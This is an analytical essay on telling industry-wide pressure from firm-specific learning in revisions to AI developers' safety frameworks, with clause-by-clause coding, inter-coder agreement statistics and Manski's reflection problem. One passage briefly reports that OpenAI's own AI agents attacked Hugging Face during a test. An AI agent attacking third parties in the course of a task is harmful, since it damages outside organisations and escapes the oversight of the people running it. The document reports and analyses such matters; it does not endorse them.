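# Comparing AI developers to tell industry-wide pressure from firm-specific learning in safety policy changes

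## Safety frameworks and the question a comparison can answer

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its AI models and deciding what safeguards those models need. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the developer Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025.

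The four best-known safety frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which Meta replaced in April 2026 with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. All four companies have rewritten their rules at least once. A developer might change its rules because it learned something about its own models, or because competition or politics was pressing on the whole industry at the time. Anyone deciding how far to rely on these documents needs to know why they changed, because a framework deserves more trust if it improves with experience than if it gives way under pressure.

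The frameworks began as voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one, but the part of the law that METR quotes leaves each developer to describe the thresholds it uses. Developers therefore still choose most of the content.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first area, a model counts as High if it meaningfully helps people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It counts as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the full engineering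 cycle for a biological threat through laboratory equipment with no human involved.

Other companies set their thresholds differently. In the passages METR collected, Google DeepMind traces the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Meta, in its original framework, started from catastrophic scenarios and asked how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out.

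A threshold can also concern the pace of a company's research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to reach the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at double its normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective scale grows ninefold, and two years' progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth. People who have seen the data can still disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold defined this precisely. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two in August 2026, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed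 the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Developers run evaluations, which are tests of dangerous abilities, typically during training, before release and again afterwards. A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so many frameworks also cover elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

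When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must apply certain safeguards. Some protect against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, checks on who gets access, and monitoring of how people use the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Under OpenAI's rules, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs security controls, protections against misuse before outside release, and protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and it committed to halting further development until it had. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight.

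The last part of a framework specifies who makes decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still names the advisory group and the board committee in those roles. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The people who have to meet the requirements therefore also draft amendments to them, which is one reason outsiders examine each amendment closely.

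### The record of versions

The table gives the date of each version. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind the dates come from the companies' own version lists.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | v1.0, 19 September | First version, December | – | – |
| 2024 | v2.0, 15 October | – | v1.0, 17 May | – |
| 2025 | v2.1, 31 March; v2.2, 14 May | v2, 15 April | v2.0, 4 February; v3.0, 22 September | Frontier AI Framework, February |
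| 2026 | v3.0, 24 February; v3.1, 2 April; v3.2, 29 April; v3.3, 26 May; v3.4, 8 July | – | v3.1, 17 April | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April |

Anthropic's version 3.4 still seems to have been current in mid-November 2026, when Zinner found nothing on the company's policy page newer than its August risk report. An October press item about an Anthropic "version 2.2" does not fit this sequence, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. Version 3.1 was the latest on Google DeepMind's own list at the end of July 2026.

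In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new Preparedness Framework was coming. In the breach, OpenAI's own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. The new framework seems not to have appeared by late November. OpenAI did publish a revised Model Spec on 29 October (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*), but that is a separate document, which describes how models should behave towards users and developers.

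The table omits several events from the autumn of 2026 because they did not change the text of any framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both are rule applications, in which a company carries out what its existing framework already requires, rather than rule changes, which rewrite the framework. Companies can also announce measures before adding them to their frameworks. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive promised a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier,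 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes the company's new measures as steps it hopes "to formalize over time". If Anthropic does write the wait into its policy, the table will gain an entry some months after the decision that caused it.

Nine of the seventeen entries fall between February and April of either 2025 or 2026. All four companies published something in those months of 2025, and three did in the same months of 2026. This clustering is weak evidence of a shared cause, because the versions differ greatly in importance and more than half of the entries are Anthropic's. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a footnote, for example, while its 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The dates also don't show whether the rules became stricter.

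### Why one company's revisions are hard to read

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework is the clearest example of the difficulty. Under version 2.2, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry but does not commit to following alone.

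Anthropic gave both learning and competition as reasons for this one revision. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that after more than two years it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. In the policy's introduction (version 3.4), it attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The two reasons are compatible, since two years of running the policy may have taught Anthropic how much competition would hurt it.

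The same ambiguity appears in much smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing tests makes them worse. That is a sensible lesson from experience, but a busy company that had missed a deadline and preferred a longer one would be expected to make the same change.

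OpenAI's explanation for its 2025 revision is also mixed and could support many different theories of why the policy changed. OpenAI gives four reasons: the experience that it and the field had gained with safety frameworks, the approach of models that could do serious damage, the faster pace of its own releases, and the growing number of laboratories building frontier models.

Companies' statements about their motives are worth considering, but there are good reasons to discount them. A company under pressure has a strong incentive to say it changed its policy because of something it learned, since that is the more flattering explanation. An admission that competition played a part is less flattering and therefore more credible, although it is also convenient because it puts some of the responsibility on rivals. A large organisation may also have had several reasons, with different ones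 persuading different people.

### What other companies add

Observers therefore look at what other developers did around the same time. To make the comparison, they need to know whether each change loosened or tightened the policy. A loosening is a change to the text that permits something the earlier text forbade, or that removes or weakens a duty, such as Anthropic's move from a three-month to a six-month interval. A tightening is a change to the text that adds a duty, lowers the point at which one applies, or forbids something the earlier text allowed. For example, Anthropic's version 3.2 gave its trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. A new version can easily contain both kinds of change.

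One explanation is a common shock, an event or condition that affects several developers at about the same time, such as a new law, a change of government or a sudden jump in competition. The other is firm-specific learning, in which a company changes its policy because of what it found out from its own models, tests or incidents.

Suppose, as a parallel, that several airlines stop serving free meals on short flights in the same month. Each may say that it listened to its passengers, but a passenger who notices that they all did it together will suspect fuel prices or a weak economy. If instead one airline changes how it loads cargo after an accident of its own, while the others keep their procedures, the accident is the likely reason. In both cases, the useful evidence is which other airlines made the same change, and when. The other airlines show roughly what this one would have done if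 it had faced only the conditions they all faced.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers. According to a 2026 reading of their texts, all four companies have weakened their pledges to pause when safeguards are not ready, so a common shock is worth investigating. If one company tightens its rules after an alarming result from its own model and the other three do nothing, firm-specific learning is the better guess. It is still a guess, because that company may have faced pressure that its rivals did not.

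The comparison is further complicated because these companies read one another's frameworks. In the footnotes to its 2025 revision, OpenAI notes that two of its new internal reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Such borrowing can make rules stricter or weaker. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, welcomes parts of the 2026 rewrite but raises the concern that other developers will treat it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, a loosening that began at one company would spread to the others over a few months, and on a list of dates it would look much like four separate responses to the same pressure.

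## Turning policy revisions into comparable data

People who read the same revision often disagree about what it did. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025, "clearly better" than its predecessor but still inadequate. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". If readers can't agree on whether one company loosened its rules, they can't say whether four companies did so together. It helps to code the revisions, which means breaking each one into small changes and recording the same facts about every change.

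### How to code a clause

The best unit of comparison is the clause, meaning a single duty, permission or threshold. Some new versions of a policy change much more than others, so counting versions would give Anthropic's amended footnote the same weight as its complete rewrite.

For each clause, including any that were deleted, the coder copies the old and new wording side by side. A company's own list of changes is a poor substitute because it can be incomplete. OpenAI listed twelve key changes in its 2025 revision but didn't mention that it had dropped its promise of independent audits and narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular task).

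The coder also has to check whether a missing clause has moved to another document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California and EU law separately from the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a similar second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, with thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no such thresholds.

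The coder next records whether the change loosens the policy, tightens it, is neutral or is unclear. The coder should judge this by what the text now permits or requires, regardless of whether the change was wise. Dropping a useless test still counts as loosening, and so does even a one-word change from "will" to "may", because it makes a duty optional.

The date of a policy change is hard to establish because companies rarely disclose when they made the decision, which is the date needed for a comparison with outside events. The published date shows when the new rule took effect. Often the best available estimate is an interval. On 7 February 2025, in an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still described its old release rule as current, and it published the new one on 15 April. The public change therefore happened within a period of about ten weeks, although OpenAI may have been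 drafting the new text for much longer. Lists of versions can also have gaps. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, lists a version 1.1 of Meta's original framework from July 2025, which is easy to miss between the two major releases.

Coders should also distinguish changes to a rule from applications of it. If a coder recorded OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra as a tightening, the data would show OpenAI changing its policy in response to a finding, when it was applying a policy it had written more than a year earlier.

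Finally, the coder notes whether the old clause ever made the company do something it would otherwise have avoided, such as delaying a release. Outsiders often can't tell, so this entry needs an "unknown" option. The entry matters because deleting a rule that is about to block a product is much more significant than deleting one that has never had any effect.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision, clause by clause

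OpenAI's revision of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a good test of the scheme because it changed almost everything at once. The table compares the main clauses of the beta with those of version 2.

| Clause | 2023 text | 2025 text | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked risk with four levels | Handled outside the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked risk | Research category | Loosening |
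| Models that replicate or act for long periods on their own | Tracked risk, under "model autonomy" | Research categories | Loosening |
| High threshold, biology and chemistry | Helps an expert create a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create any threat | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Loosening |
| Critical threshold, cybersecurity | Finds and exploits flaws across all software projects | Does so in many hardened, critical systems | Tightening |
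| Release | Risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Unclear |
| Tests on fine-tuned models | On versions trained for the specific misuse | Depends on the access users will have | Loosening |
| Repeat tests | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before covered releases, and during training if forecasts justify it | Loosening |
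| Independent checks | Outside auditors review the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Loosening |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | None | Loosening |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own, under conditions | Loosening |
| Safeguards Report | None | A report on whether safeguards are sufficient | Tightening |
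| Misaligned models in internal use | No specific safeguards at the High level | Safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Tightening |
| Publication | A scorecard of risk levels | Test results, reasons for release, and safeguards for High models | Tightening |
| Review of the framework | No fixed interval | At least once a year | Tightening |

*Persuasion.* In 2023, OpenAI tested whether models could change people's beliefs. A model would have counted as High if it were as persuasive as someone able to shift opinion across a whole country. In 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and moved the subject to its usage policies, Model Spec and misuse investigations. This change is a loosening because OpenAI no longer had to test for persuasion under the framework before releasing a model, though the other measures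 may be useful.

Experts disagreed about whether the change was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn he thought it was, because language models were becoming so persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that persuasion could be dangerous for children and for people under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher who asked not to be named considered the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also said it "seems right". A coder can set this disagreement aside because it was about the change's merit, and none of them disputed its direction.

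*Release.* The direction of this change is in doubt. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Their summary omits that the old limit applied to the risk score after safeguards. Under both versions of the policy, OpenAI could release a model with High abilities if its safeguards were strong enough. A coder who relied on the press report would see a much larger loosening than one who compared the two versions.

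OpenAI did change how it decides whether the protection is good enough. Under the 2023 rules, it reran its tests for dangerous abilities on the protected model and looked for a lower score. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed. Stein-Perlman agreed, since a model can refuse every direct request in a test and still help a user who finds a way around the refusals. Under the new rules, OpenAI identifies the ways a release could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and gathers evidence that they work. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is a better way to check safeguards, but the standard is vaguer. AI Lab Watch complains that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify how confident OpenAI must be. It is probably fairest to split the row in two, recording the method as a tightening and the standard as a loosening.

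The old limit had probably never blocked a release. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. It also removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. "Medium" had been the highest level allowed for release, so that description makes little sense unless no model had come close to exceeding it. But OpenAI also expected models that could cause severe harm soon, which means it rewrote the limit shortly before it was likely to matter. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a related point to Goldman and Kahn, saying it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models approached them.

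*Testing and audits.* Adler's main criticism was that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under version 2, the company tests a variant that rarely refuses requests and adjusts its methods to the access users will have, for example by fine-tuning models whose weights it plans to release. This change and the one to outside audits both clearly loosen the policy's text. But Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI had ignored both of the old commitments, and he describes the new wording on outside review as "weaker but more honest". If he is right, OpenAI loosened its text without changing its behaviour. He is a harsh critic of OpenAI and offers little evidence for this claim, so "probably never bound" is a safer entry than "never bound".

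*New duties.* The clearest tightening is the Safeguards Report, in which OpenAI must set out how a release could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each possibility, how well they work and what risk remains. Safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, are also new at the High level. Stein-Perlman counts them among the main improvements but notes that only the cybersecurity threshold clearly triggers them. He also welcomes the publication clause but expects OpenAI to keep publishing roughly what it already did. A tightening on paper, like a loosening, can therefore change little in practice. The yearly review is also a weak duty, because a review that leaves the text unchanged would satisfy it.

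Some critics inferred a cause directly from the text. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure really governs the company's decisions. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the update reflected what it had learned from its own testing, outside experts and the wider field. Either explanation may be right, but a coder shouldn't choose between them at this stage, because that would build into the data the answer that the comparison is supposed to find.

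### Why net scores mislead

The table has nine loosenings, five tightenings and one unclear case, which gives the revision a net score of minus four. That score depends on how the coder divides the text. Without misreading anything, another coder could treat the three demoted or removed risks as one change, combine the two clauses on testing, and combine audits with drills, which the 2023 text listed together as accountability measures. That coder would count five loosenings and five tightenings, for a score of zero.

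A net score also treats all clauses as equally important, so adding a yearly review can cancel out the loss of independent audits in the score even though it does not make up for that loss. Weighting the clauses would help in principle, but the weights would reflect the coder's view of which risks matter most. To compare companies, it is more useful to follow one kind of clause at a time, such as outside review or release conditions, and record whether and how each company changed it.

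The same approach works for version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the framework has "tracked capability levels", which mark a risk of significant harm, below the critical levels, which mark a risk of severe harm. Reaching either level triggers work on safeguards. The addition tightens the policy because some duties now begin earlier. However, the coder needs to confirm that each tracked level is new, because renaming a critical level as a tracked one would weaken the rules.

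The version also raises the recommended security level for misuse risks to SL2+, on a scale of protection against theft from the research organisation RAND. This too tightens the policy, but only to a limited extent, because Google DeepMind recommends the level rather than requiring it and adopts RAND's security goals and principles without the specific measures RAND lists.

### What existing trackers measure

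Several organisations already track these documents, but they measure different things. The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. The institute sends evidence about each company to a panel of experts, who give it a letter grade in each of six areas, including "Safety Frameworks", which covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The table compares the Winter 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) with the Summer 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

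| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Implied change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.65) | B- | Up 0.05 to 0.35 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.55) | C+ | Down 0.25 to up 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.45) | C | Down 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Meta | D+ (1.62) | C- | Up 0.08 to 0.38 |

The summer edition gives only letters for this area, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes that the institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter, as it seems to have done in winter, when a score of 3.18 became a B (3.0) even though B+ (3.3) was closer.

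Two companies' grades rose, one fell and one stayed the same. Yet the Future of Life Institute also reports in the summer edition that all four had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. The grades don't match this finding partly because they measure the quality of a whole framework, and a pause pledge is only one element of it. Reviewers praised Anthropic's detailed thresholds and its provision for external review, but one said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grade changes and the finding about pledges also cover different periods. The reviewers' complaint about OpenAI concerns version 2 of its framework, which was already in force when the winter panel graded it. Google DeepMind's grade fell even though the company had tightened some clauses in version 3.1 between the two editions.

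Changes to the panel add more uncertainty. The winter panel had eight members and the summer panel seven, because Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. Not every reviewer grades every area, and each decides how much weight to give the four indicators. If four people graded this area, one reviewer moving from B- to B would raise the average by 0.075, more than the 0.05 points Anthropic needed to reach a B-. The indicators stayed the same, but the institute added several US state laws to the summer panel's background material, which could have changed what reviewers expected.

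OpenAI provides a rough check because both panels graded the same version of its framework, so any change in its score would have to come from the reviewers or from the other evidence they saw. However, an unchanged letter grade could hide a change in the score of up to a quarter of a point.

The institute is also an advocacy organisation. Its president, Max Tegmark, publicly criticised OpenAI's 2025 revision as part of a race to the bottom. The panel members assign the grades, which gives them some independence, but the institute chooses the panel and assembles the evidence.

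METR's *Common Elements* is more useful for finding out what the frameworks contain, because it groups passages by subject and readers can easily see which companies include a given kind of clause. However, it covers the frameworks at only one point in time, and its count of halting conditions would stay the same if a company kept its clause but made it much weaker.

Before they can compare versions, coders need the superseded texts, and companies may replace or move their own files. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, helps with this and holds a copy of the 2023 OpenAI framework. Coders still have to decide whether each clause became stricter or looser.

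Automated comparison can speed up that work. A program that highlights differences line by line works well for a small amendment, but it would mark nearly every line of a complete rewrite, such as OpenAI's, as new. A language model could match clauses by meaning and suggest a direction of change for each, although people should check its answers, particularly if one of the four companies built it.

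### Disagreement between coders

At least two people should code each revision independently. A simple percentage overstates how well they agree, because two coders who both choose "loosening" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders classify the fifteen OpenAI clauses and agree on twelve, or 80%. If each marks nine as loosenings, five as tightenings and one as unclear, they would agree on about 48% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then about 0.62, which is respectable but much less impressive than 80%.

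Coders can also agree because they share a bias. Someone who believes competition drives the whole industry may read every ambiguous clause as a loosening. If both coders do this for all four companies, their data will show the companies loosening their policies together, which is the pattern that suggests a common cause.

Blind coding reduces the problem. An organiser removes company names and dates, replaces distinctive terms such as "Critical Capability Level" with neutral ones, and shows coders each pair of clauses in random order. The coders then say which text is stricter without knowing which came first. Most people qualified to do this will recognise well-known passages, but the method is still worth using for unclear clauses like OpenAI's release rule, where expectations can most affect the answer. Where coders still disagree, the dataset should keep both answers so that anyone comparing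 the companies can check whether using the other answer changes the result.

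## What each explanation predicts

Once the coders have finished, an observer has a list of dated changes, each marked as a loosening or a tightening. Before looking for causes, the observer should decide what pattern each possible cause would produce in the list. Otherwise almost any pattern can seem to support the explanation they already favoured.

### A model of one change

Suppose the observer follows one kind of clause, such as outside review, across several companies. A simple model treats the change at company i in period t as the sum of five parts:

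Δᵢₜ = aᵢ + eᵢSₜ + bᵢFᵢₜ + cᵢRᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ + uᵢₜ

A positive Δ is a tightening and a negative Δ is a loosening.

- aᵢ is the company's usual tendency, such as a habit of adding detail at every yearly review.
- Sₜ is a common shock, and eᵢ is the company's exposure, meaning how strongly the shock bears on it.
- Fᵢₜ is what the company found out from its own models, tests or incidents, and bᵢ is how strongly it responds.
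- Rᵢ₍ₜ₋₁₎ is the change that its rivals made in the previous period, and cᵢ is how closely it follows them.
- uᵢₜ is noise, which covers everything else, such as a new lawyer who prefers shorter documents.

Four companies with a few revisions each don't provide enough data to estimate these numbers, but the model is still useful for seeing how one cause can hide another. Suppose competition intensifies and S is −2. Company A has an exposure of 1, so it loosens its rules by 2. Company B has an exposure of 0.5, so competition alone would loosen its rules by 1, but an alarming result from its own tests offsets this and it leaves its text unchanged. An observer who sees one company loosen its rules and the other do nothing might conclude that A had a private reason, when only B did.

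Industry-wide pressure is likely to affect the four companies in this comparison unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on selling access to AI models, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers are part of larger companies that earn most of their money from advertising. A price war over AI models would therefore put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. If only those two loosened their safety policies, the cause could still be a pressure that all four face.

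Subtracting the average change at a company's rivals isolates the effect of its own reasons only if the common shock affects every company equally. In the example, subtracting B's change from A's makes A appear to have loosened by 2 for its own reasons, although the shock caused all of it. Subtraction also understates the effect of a company's own reasons if rivals copy it. If A tightens by 2 after a finding of its own and B copies it by tightening by 1, the difference is 1, which is half the finding's effect on A.

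The parts of the model do lead to different expectations about the record:

| Source of change | Timing | Direction | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tendency | Regular, often at scheduled reviews | As in the company's earlier revisions | Varies | The company's own style |
| Common shock | Several companies within months of the event | Usually the same | Clauses that the event made costly or outdated | Different words for a similar change, unless a law supplies the terms |
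| Own findings | After the finding, with no matching change elsewhere | Either | The ability or safeguard that the finding concerned | Details of the test or incident |
| Rivals' changes | After a rival publishes, one company at a time | The same as the rival's | The clause that the rival changed | Borrowed phrases or citations |
| Noise | No pattern | Either | No pattern | No pattern |

Timing can rule out a cause more firmly than it can establish one. If a company decided on a change before an event, the event didn't cause it, unless the company anticipated the event. This test is hard to apply when outsiders can date a decision only to within several weeks.

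The subject of a policy change also helps distinguish the explanations. A company that learned from a surprising biology test result should change its biology threshold, its safeguards against biological misuse or the way it runs the test. If it instead relaxes its duty to publish reports, the test result explains very little of the change. Wording can show that one company borrowed from another, as it did when OpenAI's footnotes acknowledged Anthropic and Meta. But two companies may use the same phrase because both took it from a law or the same outside adviser.

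### Pressure and learning can each be shared or private

The model separates shared causes from private ones, but not pressure from learning. The common shock S could be pressure, such as a price war, or learning, such as from a widely read scientific paper. Pressure on a single company has no separate term, so it is included in the noise. The table shows the two distinctions separately.

| | Pressure | Learning |
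|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | A price war makes delays expensive for everyone, and several companies relax their release rules. | A published study reveals that a common test misses dangerous abilities, and several companies replace it. |
| **One company** | A company needs a product launch to complete a funding round, and it relaxes its release rule alone. | A company's own model behaves dangerously in a test, and the company adds a safeguard alone. |

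Shared learning, in which the same evidence leads several companies to change their policies, can look very much like shared pressure in a list of dates. OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop relying on repeat tests of protected models is a possible example. If published research had led other companies to drop similar tests that spring, coders could have recorded several loosenings at once even though no company had given way to pressure.

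A company that changes its safety policy alone has not necessarily learned something. It may have lost a large contract to a rival with fewer restrictions, or its investors may want a release date. These pressures need not affect the other three companies, and outsiders may never hear of them.

The direction of a policy change also does not show whether pressure or learning caused it, though people often read loosening as a sign of pressure and tightening as a sign of learning. A company may drop a duty after learning that a test is useless or that a safeguard works better than it feared. Pressure can also make rules stricter, whether it comes from a law such as California's or from a major customer that insists on outside testing before signing a contract.

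Telling pressure from learning requires evidence beyond the date and direction of the change. If a company learned something, there should be a finding that came before the change and would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain from it. If the company was under pressure, it should have been about to lose money, time or political support because of the old rule. What the company does later is also evidence, because a company that loosened its rules under pressure has some reason to restore them once the pressure eases, while one that dropped a test it found useless does not. This sign is imperfect, because companies rarely resume a duty voluntarily once they have got rid of it.

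### The reflection problem

Companies that influence one another create a further difficulty, which economists call the reflection problem. Its classic statement is *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working paper that became a journal article in 1993. One of its examples is teenagers who drop out of school. A teenager may be more likely to leave because many schoolmates are leaving, which Manski calls an endogenous effect. The cause may instead be the schoolmates' backgrounds, such as their families' incomes, which he calls an exogenous effect. Or something about the school may affect every student directly. In all three cases, teenagers at the same school will tend to behave alike.

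A stripped-down version of Manski's linear model makes the problem clear. Suppose each company's change equals a shared push, g, plus a fraction, β, of the group's average change, m. Averaging over the group gives:

m = g + βm, so m = g / (1 − β)

If the companies ignore one another, β is 0, and a push of −2 produces an average loosening of 2. If each company responds to the others by moving half as far as the group does, β is 0.5, and a push of −1 produces the same average loosening. An observer who sees only the loosening can't tell whether the companies responded separately to strong pressure or amplified weak pressure by following one another.

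Whether the companies influence one another matters to anyone who wants to change their behaviour. Suppose a regulator pushes every company an additional 1 towards stricter rules. The average tightens by 1 if the companies ignore one another and by 2 if β is 0.5. Manski makes a similar point about schools, where two models that fit past results equally well can give different forecasts of a teaching reform's effects. Mutual influence would also make persuading a single company to tighten its rules more worthwhile, since others might follow.

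The name comes from the form of the equations, which relate each group member's behaviour to the average of that behaviour across the group, much as a person might be compared with a blurred reflection. The two will match to some extent even if nobody in the group pays attention to anyone else.

Manski showed that a researcher who does not already know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from their behaviour, and cannot establish that they influence one another at all. Observers often compare OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta because they are well known and have published frameworks, but these companies may also watch other developers. Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, might pay more attention to Chinese developers that do the same.

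Even a researcher who knows the right groups cannot separate influence from circumstances in Manski's linear model if everyone within a group has the same circumstances, or if average circumstances are the same in every group. The four AI companies are even harder to study because they form a single group, with no other group for comparison. Cohen-Cole (2004) argues that the problem can be solved when people respond to several groups, including ones they don't belong to. For AI companies, this would require a comparable set of developers elsewhere with their own frameworks, and some knowledge of who follows whom.

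The model above uses rivals' changes from the previous period because a company can't copy a change that hasn't happened yet. Manski accepts that a time lag can help, but only if the researcher knows how long influence takes to work. He found that studies simply assumed an answer, from no delay to a whole generation. In 2026, Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions of their safety policies about six and seven weeks after Anthropic published its version 3.0. Those gaps are long enough for a company to copy a rival's clause, but also short enough for all three to have been responding to the same earlier event, with some taking longer over the drafting.

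Manski's observation that people can't respond to group behaviour they don't know about provides a usable test. If a company's internal records proved that it had decided on a change before its rival published, and nobody had leaked the rival's plans, that would rule out imitation.

Manski concludes that researchers cannot draw firm conclusions from behaviour alone, and that they also need experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted. Researchers cannot randomly assign AI companies to different competitors, so they need the companies' accounts, even though these are unreliable for the reasons given earlier. An internal memo from before a decision is likely to be more informative than the announcement that followed it, because its author had less reason to make the decision look good to the public.

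### How policies spread

Political scientists have studied these problems with far more cases. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%, while many governments sold state companies and opened their economies to foreign capital. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on this change, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) consider whether governments influenced one another. Their null hypothesis, the assumption a researcher tries to disprove, is that each government decided independently. Independent governments can still change together if they all face the same shock, such as a change in world prices. In the model above, this hypothesis means that c is zero for every company. To reject it, a researcher has to find that companies' own circumstances and shared shocks can't explain when they changed their policies.

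Simmons and colleagues describe four channels through which one government's policy can affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation, which other researchers call imitation.

*Coercion.* A powerful actor can penalize weaker ones for refusing a policy. To show that this happened, researchers need to identify the actor, confirm that it wanted the policy, and find that the countries that adopted the policy depended on that actor. If the International Monetary Fund was responsible, for example, the countries most in need of its loans should have been the most likely to comply. In AI, the powerful actor could be a government that both regulates developers and buys their products. The companies that rely most on government business should then respond most strongly, but a common shock with unequal exposure would produce the same pattern.

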